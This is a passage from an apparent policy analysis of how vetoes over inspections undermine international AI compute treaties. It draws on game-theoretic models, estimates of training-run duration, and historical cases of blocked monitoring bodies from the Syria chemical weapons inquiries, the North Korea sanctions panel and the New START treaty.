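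How much this helps depends on the size of the site. Outsiders can probably find one with 10,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000. A veto over visits does the most damage between those sizes, for example at a hall with 3,000 chips, because outside evidence is likely to be only suggestive and a visit would settle the matter. States without their own satellites would depend on what the two council members chose to tell them.

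### Who decides in the other proposals

Other proposals for AI treaties go into less detail about voting. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with a global cap on training compute. Its parties would commit to negotiating an international agency to enforce the cap, which leaves how the agency would make decisions to those later talks. A state that disliked inspections could accept the cap and then drag out the talks, and until they ended there would be no agency to carry out inspections.

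*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI Safety Institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The abstract gives no rule for what happens when the institutes disagree. If any one institute could order a pause, a disagreement would stop the training, as it does before a run starts in the November agreement. If all the institutes had to agree to a pause, the institute of the developer's own country could keep the run going. Such institutes are usually part of a government or close to one, so the state under review would in practice have a veto.

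The latest proposal comes from two law professors writing in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. To be independent, auditors need more than expertise. An auditor who needs the audited government's vote to enter a data centre or publish her findings is in much the same position as the inspectors waiting outside the hall in China.

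## Why a state would block a review

A state may block a review because it has cheated, because it wants to protect its secrets, or because the suspected state is an ally. Other members often cannot tell which reason applies, which makes blocking less risky for states that have cheated.

### When the right to block makes cheating pay

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how the right to block can undo deterrence. Suppose a state gains G from secretly training a model above the compute threshold. With probability d, someone becomes suspicious and asks for a review. The review proves the violation, and the state keeps G but loses L through sanctions and lost chip supplies. Without blocking, the expected loss from cheating is dL, so a state that weighs only this loss against G will comply if dL is greater than G. With G = 10, L = 30 and d = 0.8, the expected loss is 24, which is greater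 than the gain of 10, so the state complies.

Now suppose the state can always block the review, but doing so causes it a loss of c through reduced goodwill and added suspicion. Once suspected, it will choose the smaller loss, either the penalty or the block. The expected loss from cheating therefore falls to d times the smaller of L and c. If c = 5, the expected loss is 4, which is less than the same gain of 10, so the state cheats.

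Neither better instruments nor harsher penalties would restore deterrence. Perfect instruments would raise d to 1, but the expected cost would rise only to 5. A tenfold increase in L would change nothing, because a state that blocks the review avoids L. At d = 0.8, deterrence would require the cost of blocking to exceed 12.5.

Deterrence also improves if blocks sometimes fail. If they fail half the time, a suspected cheat loses 5 on the attempt and a further 30 half the time, or 20 on average. Allowing for the chance that cheating goes unsuspected, the expected loss from cheating rises to 16, which is more than the gain of 10. But a suspected state may have several chances to block, as China did at the inspection, the finding and the penalty under the November agreement. If a state could make up to three attempts, each with a loss of 5 and an even chance of working, and stopped after its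 first success, its average loss once suspected would be 12.5. The expected loss from cheating would then be 10, the same as the gain.

The size of a state's gain from cheating is uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the benefits of a more capable model go mostly to its developers, while everyone shares the catastrophic risks. A government may therefore want to cheat even if it thinks the world would be worse off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) measures an agreement's stability by how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning the AI race, and suggests that verification helps by making a large lead harder to build. Blocking a review gives the defector more time to build that lead, so it probably increases the gain from cheating as well as reducing the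 expected penalty.

### The secrets of an honest state

Even a state that has kept the rules may have reason to block a review, because inspectors learn more than whether it has complied. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control of any kind. Monitoring has to reveal enough for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that the other side would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. In the paper's formal model, these requirements set a minimum and a maximum level of openness, and no deal is possible if the minimum is higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because a state could safely open up as far as necessary.

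Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods whose arms races make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, because spies could see a battleship under construction years before it was ready. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, since factories could switch from civilian to military planes. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have shown France how little Britain had in its stores and cast doubt on its promise to defend France. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The two sides agreed on a treaty on intermediate-range missiles only after negotiators devised narrower inspections, including a factory sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of a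 banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

The third case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and security offices. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, so the cases cannot show how often secrecy is the decisive obstacle. Earlier scholars gave more weight to domestic politics. But Britain and Iraq show that a state may resist inspectors even when it has no banned weapons to hide.

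Inspecting a cluster that trains commercial models could expose any work it also does for the army or the intelligence services. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), inspectors who check whether a run stayed below a threshold could learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Daley borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses complicate arms control. Satellites can easily identify a missile silo, but a fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large data centre is as easy to see as a silo, but it is about as hard to tell what its chips are doing as what a fermenter is making.

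Daley argues that better instruments can make this problem worse, even though they let inspectors verify more from outside. An AI system that can detect a forbidden training run in records of chip use can also infer other things from them, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The inspected state must also consider what a rival could learn from stored records using AI developed a few years later. It therefore hands over less data, which leaves the rival less sure that it has complied. The rival asks for more access, and domestic opponents of the agreement cite the uncertainty as proof that nobody can verify it. More access then revives the fear of spying, so a better monitor can make agreement harder to reach.

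Daley does not estimate how strong this feedback loop would be. To slow it, he wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from all other information and lets the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. He says he can only conjecture whether this could work against a determined state.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, plays down the harm of exposing secrets to inspectors. It argues that rival states could already steal much of what inspectors would see, because staff move between laboratories and spies can bribe them or break into company networks. It therefore proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors read-only access to the messages, code and logs of each other's leading AI companies. The argument is fairly persuasive for commercial secrets, though a state that can steal some of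 them would still gain from seeing all of them. It is less persuasive for clusters that also do military work, which states guard more closely. Where the argument holds, a state that is complying with the agreement has little reason to block a review, so blocking one looks more like a sign of a violation.

### What other members can infer from a block

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a state which blocks has cheated:

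P(cheated | blocks) = P(blocks | cheated) × P(cheated) / P(blocks)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 suspected states have cheated, and that all 100 block a review. If 5% of the 900 honest states also block, that adds 45, so the probability that a blocking state has cheated is 100/145, or 69%. If half the honest states block, that adds 450, and the probability falls to 100/550, or 18%.

The evidence before the block also matters. If the probability of cheating was already 50% based on satellite images, a block would raise it to 95% in the first case and 67% in the second. A government with good intelligence of its own can therefore learn more from a block than one that has heard only a rumour.

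What others infer also affects the cost of blocking. Suppose that blocking costs a state 20 times the probability that others then assign to its guilt. If 5% of honest states block, c is 13.8, which is just above the 12.5 needed for deterrence. If half of them block, c is 3.6, and cheating pays. Honest states that block thus give cover to those that have cheated. A less revealing inspection could therefore strengthen deterrence even if it were no better at finding violations, because fewer honest states would block it. (This effect limits itself to some extent. When fewer states cheat, a block looks more innocent and so costs less.)

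### Why innocent states do not all open up

Under what economists call unravelling, innocent states would accept reviews in order to clear their names. Those with the least to lose would let inspectors in first. The states that still blocked would then look more suspicious as a group, which would push the next most willing to open up, and so on until only cheats blocked. If this worked, blocking a review would reveal that a state was cheating.

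Suspicion of states that block can lead every honest state to accept inspection if inspections do them no harm, but this process can stop early if inspections are harmful. Suppose again that a state loses 20 times its apparent probability of guilt from suspicion, and that honest states' losses from an inspection are spread evenly from 0 to 10. If every state blocks, others learn nothing, so the apparent probability of guilt stays at 10% and each state loses 2 from suspicion. The fifth of honest states that would lose less than 2 from an inspection therefore accept one. This raises the probability of guilt among the rest to 12% and the loss from suspicion to 2.4, so a few more accept. The process soon stops, with 74% of honest states still blocking and a 13% chance that a state which blocks has cheated. If no honest state lost more than 1 from an inspection, all of them would accept in the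 first round.

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows that unravelling, in which refusing inspection comes to imply guilt, can fail even if inspections are perfectly reliable and cost almost nothing. In the paper's model, a big power decides whether to attack a small power that may have acquired advanced weapons. Some leaders of the big power are opportunists, who would attack an unarmed state but usually not an armed one. An unarmed state therefore refuses inspections, because a clean result would invite an attack. An armed state may also refuse, because the big power might take an open display of weapons as a sign of a reckless leader who would share them with terrorists. If both refuse, a refusal does not show whether the state is armed.

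Refusal can even reduce arming in this model. Baliga and Sjöström concentrate on cases where a small power would certainly try to arm if it could not hide its weakness. If it can leave its rival in doubt about whether it is armed, it has less need for weapons and may not build them. When weapons are fairly expensive, the doubt makes every type of big-power leader better off, including the opportunists. When they are cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and at least some opportunists would rather have inspections. Doubt also leads some opportunists to attack a state that turns out to be armed, which full disclosure would have prevented.

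A government that was behind in AI might similarly want its rivals to wonder whether a guarded hall was full of chips. The parallel is imperfect because the small power in the model has not promised to stay unarmed, whereas a member of a compute agreement has promised to respect the limits. Keeping its rivals uncertain would therefore make it look as if it were cheating.

Researchers also disagree about how well this theory fits Iraq. Baliga and Sjöström cite evidence that Saddam Hussein refused to dispel doubts about his weapons for fear of emboldening his enemies. Coe and Vaynman rely on later research that found no evidence of a bluff aimed at Iran, and they argue that he resisted inspections because he feared being overthrown. In both accounts, he had a reason to keep inspectors out even if he had no banned weapons.

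### How much a delay is worth

A state that has cheated may only need to delay a review until its training run finishes. The length of a run is its total compute divided by the product of the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved in practice). The table assumes 40% utilisation and a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second), about that of an H100.

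| Chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 293 days |
| 3,000 | 10 days | 98 days |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 59 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |

Under the timetable in the September draft, inspectors would enter the suspected hall in China on the sixth or seventh day after the complaint. With 3,000 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP that began on the day of the complaint would then need only three or four more days to finish. With 5,000 chips, it would probably finish before the inspectors arrived, even without a block. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about two months or more on either cluster, so China would need a much longer delay to complete it before an inspection.

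Inspectors could not reach a site with 100,000 chips within seven hours, but members would almost certainly know about it and could monitor it permanently. Sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips are harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's 20 million leading AI chips have no known owner. Some of these chips may be in ordinary commercial use, but the total is enough to fill many halls of a few thousand chips each, and a short delay helps a cheating state most at halls of that size.

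Once the run is over, the result is a file that the state can copy and move. Daley writes that detection at this point provides "information, not a warning". The simple model assumed that a cheat keeps its gain of 10 whether or not a review exposes it. If inspectors arrive in time to stop the run, it loses that gain and pays the penalty of 30 as well. A delay that lets the run finish is therefore worth 10 even if the full penalty follows, so a cheat would happily pay 5 for it. (Automatic triggers, which take effect without a vote, are meant to remove this advantage.)

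Delay also leaves the rival less time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind it, in which both pause work on more capable AI. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower catches up. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower resumes at the start of the pause. Because both countries keep accumulating chips, this falls to 8.6 months if it resumes after one year and 5.7 months after two. As the time to respond shrinks, the two countries need more monitoring, which eventually costs them more than the agreement is worth.

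In Gan's main example, the agreement can last until month 18.9 if the leader can restart immediately, month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and month 10.9 if it takes two. A block that held up the finding by a month would delay the restart by the same amount, so if the countries expected such blocks, each month of delay would shorten the agreement by about four months. If monitoring were half the price, the agreement could last until about month 32, and the first month of delay would shorten it by only about one month.

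These dates follow from values that Gan chose for illustration, including what each country thinks control of AI is worth, so they are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since any delay leaves less time to respond. Gan also counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the harm to security from exposed secrets, which would make agreement harder. Delay is especially harmful between close rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months. Under Gan's main assumption about the resources monitoring requires, these two countries could not sustain an agreement even without delay.

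### Shielding an ally

A state with a vote on the council may block a review of an ally. The ally might host the state's military bases or buy its chips, and a data centre in the ally's territory may hold the state's own secrets. Coe and Vaynman mention two further motives, drawn from research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson. Evidence that one state has cheated can make others less willing to comply, and releasing it can reveal how a government detected the cheating. A council member might therefore want to keep a violation quiet even if it did not want the ally to succeed.

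In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson compare a state that monitors the rules itself, such as the United States, with an international body such as the IAEA. In their model, the state can choose to obscure another state's violation, while the international body cannot and has no interests of its own. Vetoes in the council would partly undo this advantage of an international body, even if its inspectors were impartial.

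Protection by another state weakens deterrence more than a state's own right to block, because the protector bears most of the consequences of blocking. In the simple model, suppose an ally believes there is a 60% chance that its protector will block a review for it. The ally incurs the penalty of 30 only if someone suspects it (probability 0.8) and the protector fails to act (probability 0.4), so its expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.4 × 30 = 9.6. The gain from cheating is 10, so the ally cheats even though it is far from certain of protection.

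The protector will block a review only if keeping the ally's goodwill matters more to it than avoiding the other members' anger. It may also wrongly believe that the ally is innocent and see the request as harassment by a rival, and the ally has every reason to encourage that belief. An ally that was building superintelligence for itself could not count on protection, as noted above, but one that had committed a small violation, or that shared secrets with its protector, could be more confident.

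### How other members respond

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks an agreement can work without trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and has serious enough consequences for the cheater. A reliable way to block reviews would undermine both conditions, so other members would start to protect themselves before anyone used it.

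The mildest precaution is to hedge by staying within the limits but keeping chips, staff and plans ready for a quick restart. In Gan's main example, cutting the restart time from two months to one makes the agreement last until month 14.8 instead of month 10.9. But preparing to respond to another state's secret programme looks much like preparing to run one. An honest government might want to hide these preparations from inspectors, which would give it another reason to block a review.

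Members can also retaliate after a block. If the United States or China refused or withdrew access, AI Frontiers suggests that the other could slow its rival down with export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or covert attacks on training runs. This threat makes blocking riskier, but some retaliation would punish innocent states. With the earlier numbers, if half of honest states block, 82% of the states that block have not cheated. Retaliation then makes sense only if ignoring a cheat is at least 4.5 times as bad as punishing an innocent state. If only 5% of honest states block, retaliation makes sense even if ignoring a cheat is half as bad as punishing an innocent state. A government that thinks secret training could cause human extinction might retaliate in either case.

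Vetoing a review breaks no rule, which makes retaliation harder to justify. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that wants to arm openly can first shut out the inspectors, but its rival notices and responds at once. After a lawful veto, the rival may first have to win over its allies, some of whom may prefer to wait for proof that nobody can obtain while the review is blocked.

The rival may also be afraid to respond. Gan tests a version in which a race has an 80% chance of leading to catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after proof that the follower had cheated, so the follower has no reason to fear a response. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible after about six months of safety research, which makes a race less dangerous. A state that knew its rivals were this afraid could expect little response to blocking a review.

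If countries expect findings to be blocked, the agreement may collapse into a race. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. A 32% chance that the rival learns of a secret advance in time to respond is enough to deter it, so monitoring can be far from perfect. But if both countries could reliably block findings and neither had good intelligence of its own, that chance would fall to zero. Each would then do better to advance whatever the other did, and both would end up with 1.0. In this example, both governments would be better off if neither had the right to block, even though each may value that right when it imagines using it.

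## What happened when states blocked monitoring bodies

No AI verification body has existed yet, so the evidence on what happens when states block monitoring bodies comes from arms control, sanctions and trade. Of the seven well-documented cases, four involved bodies with many members. The other three involved commissions shared by Washington and Moscow, which are the closest match for a council shared by Washington and Beijing.

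### Chemical attacks in Syria

In August 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was carrying out chemical attacks in Syria's civil war. The UN ran it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the verification body of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW already had a fact-finding mission for Syria, but the mission could determine only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them (UN News, 2018). Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, supported the joint investigation at first, according to Arms Control Today's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*.

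The investigation's mandate would expire unless at least nine of the Security Council's 15 members voted to renew it and no permanent member voted against. Even a late renewal did harm. In the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*, delegates recalled that after a delay in 2016, experienced staff had left and the investigation had stood idle for months (six, by Uruguay's count).

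On 24 October 2017 the Security Council voted on extending the investigators' mandate by another year. The investigators were due to publish their report on a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun two days later. Russia proposed postponing the vote until 7 November so that members could read the report first, and the Council rejected this by eight votes to four. Russia then vetoed the extension, which had 11 votes in favour. Its request for a delay had some merit, since the mandate still had more than three weeks to run.

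The report blamed the Syrian government for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. On 16 November Russia again vetoed a one-year renewal, which had again received 11 votes in favour, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*. The next evening Russia vetoed a 30-day extension that Japan had drafted to leave time for talks, and the investigation ended at midnight. Twelve members had supported the extension, Russia and Bolivia had opposed it, and China had abstained.

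Russia said it could accept an extension only if the investigators corrected fundamental flaws. Other states shared some of this criticism. Egypt, for example, wanted better methods and visits to the attack sites. But Egypt voted for the 30-day extension, and the American delegate pointed out that Japan's wording was virtually the same as wording in Russia's own draft, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017). If Russia wanted only better methods, it had little to lose from another month of talks.

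Sweden's delegate had counted 60 alleged attacks that still needed investigating. After 17 November, no international body had the job of naming the attackers.

### A replacement by majority vote

Supporters of the investigation got around the veto by going to a different organisation. Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has one vote in the OPCW's conference, and none has a veto. Eleven states called a special session, at which Britain proposed that the OPCW's own staff should identify the attackers. The conference approved the proposal by 82 votes to 24 on 27 June 2018, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). India and South Africa voted against it, as well as Russia, China, Iran and Syria. Opponents also proposed five amendments, none of which got more than 23 votes.

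Britain won the vote because abstentions did not count. A decision of substance needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, so Britain needed 71 of the 106 votes cast. If the rule had required two-thirds of the 152 states that took part in the session, Britain would have needed 102 votes and lost. Russia and China tried and failed that November to obstruct the new team before it could start, according to Al-Bab's *Syria chemical attacks* (2018).

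The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. The Syrian government would not let it into the country, so the team relied on evidence that others had brought out. Its fifth report, OPCW (2026), covers a chlorine attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The team had a gas cylinder from the site, which the OPCW had stored since April 2017, as well as 53 witness statements, satellite images and more than 15,600 files. Experts simulated over 40,000 trajectories to help determine how the cylinder got there, including whether somebody had planted it to incriminate the government. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped it. The gas injured 35 people whom the team identified by name, and affected dozens more.

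The replacement has worked, but slowly. By January 2026 the team had reported on seven incidents, and its Kafr Zeita report came out more than nine years after the attack. As is usual under the convention, the team leaves any finding of a violation to the OPCW's political organs. In April 2021, a year after the team's first report, the conference acted on its work and suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15.

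The team got full access to Syria only after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. Even then, security and logistics kept it away from Kafr Zeita until the investigation was over, and its experts thought a visit so long after the attack would add little. The OPCW as a whole has gained more from the change of government. It returned to Damascus on a permanent basis in October 2025, and its staff have since visited eight suspected sites that the old government never declared, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). But security concerns forced the OPCW to evacuate its team on 17 March 2026, Syria's ambassador told Arms Control Today (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

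The OPCW's Syria missions have had less trouble with funding than with access. Twenty-eight states and the European Union have signed agreements to contribute to a voluntary fund for the missions, and contributions and pledges had reached €64 million by March 2026. The fund makes it harder for opponents to stop the work through the OPCW's regular budget.

### Sanctions on North Korea

The UN Security Council set up a Panel of Experts in 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test. The Panel's eight members, appointed by the Secretary-General, investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea and reported to a Security Council committee, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The Panel could not inspect sites in North Korea. It worked from shipping records, information from governments and visits to other countries, and published 20 reports.

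Russia and China had several ways to block the Panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Each had an expert on the Panel and a veto in the committee, and they used these to keep violations by their own companies out of the public reports, according to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025). They could also block the yearly renewal of the Panel's mandate, but for 14 years the Security Council renewed it unanimously.

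In 2024 Russia asked, in return for renewing the mandate of the Panel of Experts on North Korea, for a clause that would end all the sanctions after a year unless the Security Council renewed them. The other members postponed the vote from 22 to 28 March to allow more negotiation, which produced no new text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). The draft already included concessions, such as keeping the Panel's midterm report confidential. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

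Russia's delegate called the sanctions outdated and the Panel biased, and complained that it analysed newspaper headlines and poor-quality photos. The American delegate said Russia had vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate because the Panel had started to report on Russia's own violations (the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*). North Korea had been sending Russia shells and missiles for use in Ukraine since the autumn of 2023. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed".

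In April, the last month of the Panel's mandate, three of its experts travelled to Ukraine and reported that a missile that had hit Kharkiv was North Korean. The committee continued without investigators after the mandate ended on 30 April. By August 2026 it also had no chair, because Security Council members could not agree on how to divide such posts, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

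In October 2024 eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) outside the UN. Russia and China are not members, so they cannot edit its reports. The team's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), focused on the trade that the Panel had begun to investigate. A second report covered cybercrime and IT workers, and 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) rated it among the most comprehensive overviews of that subject. A third followed in September 2026. The United States, the European Union and Australia imposed new sanctions in October 2026 that build on the team's work, according to Anews' *EU, US, allies urges North Korea to abandon nuclear, missile programs* (2026).

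The evidence is harder for outsiders to check, though. The first report repeatedly attributes its claims to an unnamed "MSMT participating state". One such state put North Korea's deliveries of ammunition to Russia at up to 9 million rounds in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group that works from public data, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025. The two counts could both be right, since they cover different calibres and periods, but a reader cannot tell whether they are. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) gives a very wide range for the number of North Koreans working abroad, from 35,600 to 101,280.

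Another loss, according to 38 North, was the scrutiny of Russian and Chinese experts. They were often a nuisance on the Panel, but their challenges to its claims made whatever it agreed on more convincing. 38 North also expected neutral governments to ignore the new team's requests. The team has tried to win them over by warning 35 countries before it published its report on workers and by printing substantive replies. Some members of the Security Council still think the team lacks the authority of a UN body, according to Security Council Report, and North Korea calls it "illegal" (Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*). The eleven states themselves do not seem to regard the team as a full substitute. In September 2026 they asked the Security Council to restore the Panel with its old strength and structure, according to FCDO's *Joint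 Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*.

### Ceasefire monitors in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent a Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine in March 2014. Hundreds of unarmed civilian monitors patrolled eastern Ukraine, recorded ceasefire violations and heavy weapons with the help of cameras and drones, and published what they saw. All 57 OSCE states, including Russia and Ukraine, had to agree to each extension of the mission's mandate.

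Russia first blocked the extension of a smaller OSCE mission that watched two Russian border crossings, and that mission had to close in September 2021. On 31 March 2022, five weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia withheld consent to extend the main mission. Four weeks later the OSCE announced that it was closing the main mission. Courts in Russian-held territory later gave long prison sentences to some of the mission's Ukrainian staff.

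It is hard to say how much monitoring this block prevented. The invasion itself was probably the main reason monitoring stopped. The OSCE had evacuated its international monitors when the invasion began, and they could hardly have kept patrolling between two armies at war. Russia's refusal meant that the mission could not return if the fighting eased, unless Russia agreed to a new mandate.

Two OSCE measures partly filled the gap. The Moscow Mechanism lets a group of states send experts to investigate human rights without needing consensus, and 45 states used it in March 2022 with Ukraine's support. The experts reported on violations of the laws of war the following month. In November 2022 the OSCE opened a support programme in Ukraine, funded by voluntary contributions. Neither measure put monitors back on the front line. An expert report can establish what happened in a town weeks earlier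 but cannot replace a daily record of who is firing.

### Trade appeals without judges

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), blocking affected the judging of disputes rather than inspections. A panel hears a complaint that a government has broken trade rules, and the loser could appeal to a standing Appellate Body, which had seven members and needed three for each appeal. A panel's ruling takes effect unless every WTO member objects, so the loser cannot veto it. New appointments to the Appellate Body, however, needed ordinary consensus, so any one WTO member could block them.

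American governments of both parties had complained for years that the WTO's Appellate Body exceeded its powers, missed its deadlines and treated its own rulings as precedent. The Obama administration blocked one reappointment in 2016. The Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017, and on 10 December 2019 two members' terms ended, leaving one member, whose term ended in November 2020. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. By early 2025, a group of WTO countries that grew to 130 had proposed more than 80 times to start filling the vacancies, and the United States had objected every time.

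By blocking the appointment of judges to the appeals body, the United States in effect gave every losing government a veto over rulings against it. A ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can now put off the ruling indefinitely by appealing to a body with no judges. Indonesia did so in December 2022, after a panel had ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore.

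The European Union, China and others responded in 2020 with an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals between the participants. More than 50 WTO members had joined by mid-2025, counting the EU's member states separately, but the United States and India had not. The arbitrators had issued only two awards by July 2025, but that count understates the arrangement's value, since governments that know they cannot escape a ruling are more likely to settle or comply. In the second award, the arbitrators found against China in a patent dispute brought by the EU. The arrangement therefore binds at least one great power, though only because China chose to join.

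### Commissions with two members

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let the United States and the Soviet Union build new early-warning radars only at the edge of their territory and facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help guide missile defences. The treaty's Standing Consultative Commission dealt with doubts about compliance. It met in private, had no inspectors and could reach a conclusion only if both governments agreed.

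In July 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The United States raised it in the commission that autumn. Soviet delegates replied that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and they made counter-accusations about American radars in Greenland and Britain. The commission reached no common finding for six years, because continued Soviet disagreement was enough to prevent one.

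The United States lost little monitoring, because its satellites could watch the site throughout. In September 1987 the Soviet government let a group of American congressmen visit, and it halted construction soon afterwards. The United States meanwhile refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union tore it down before it had operated. National technical means and outside pressure eventually succeeded where the commission had failed. But the United States had time because a radar takes years to build, whereas on the earlier figures a hall with 3,000 chips needs ten days to pass 10²⁴ FLOP.

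The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the text provided, but its Special Verification Commission remained. Neither side could outvote the other in the commission. In 2013 American officials told Russia that they suspected it of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2014 they accused it publicly. The commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without resolving the dispute. Russia at first denied having any such missile. After the United States named the model, the 9M729, Russia acknowledged it but insisted that its range was below 500 kilometres. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania.

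In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers the launcher and canister of its 9M729 missile. American officials did not attend, arguing that a static display could not show the missile's range. A data centre tour would have the same weakness, because inspectors would see the chips but not what they had been used for. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, and nothing replaced the treaty's Special Verification Commission. Russia promised not to be the first to deploy such missiles, but nobody was there to verify this, and it abandoned the promise in August 2025.

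New START had much stronger verification. It took effect in February 2011 and gave each side seven years to get down to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted the warheads on it, which satellites cannot do. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections when the pandemic led them to pause in March 2020. A Bilateral Consultative Commission dealt with disputes.

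Russia withdrew from this system in steps. On 8 August 2022, when the United States wanted to resume inspections, Russia used a clause on temporary exemptions to close all its sites to them, arguing that sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling. In November it called off a meeting of the commission in Cairo, days before it was due to start. In January 2023 the US State Department said that both refusals broke the treaty. On 21 February Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Russia said it would still respect the limits. The United States then stopped sharing much of its own data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without another inspection.

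Each country has since had to rely on its own intelligence, which is a poor substitute for inspections when counting warheads. The State Department concluded that Russia had probably stayed within the warhead limit in 2023. For 2024 it could no longer determine this, and thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit for part of the year. An excess that small would hardly change the military balance, but inspecting individual missiles would have reduced the uncertainty in a way that satellites could not.

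### Whether the replacements kept access

| Body | How a state blocked it | Replacement | Access to sites afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint investigation in Syria | Vetoes of renewal, 2017 | OPCW team, by majority vote | None in Syria until the government fell |
| Panel of Experts on North Korea | Veto of renewal, 2024 | Team of 11 states | None in North Korea, as before |
| OSCE mission in Ukraine | No consensus on renewal, 2022 | Expert missions and a support programme | No monitors on the front line |
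| WTO Appellate Body | No consensus on appointments, from 2017 | Interim appeal arrangement | Not needed |
| Commission on missile defence | No agreed finding, 1983–89 | None | One visit by invitation |
| Commission under the INF Treaty | No agreed finding, 2016–17 | None | A static display |
| New START inspections and commission | Refusals, 2022–23 | None | None |

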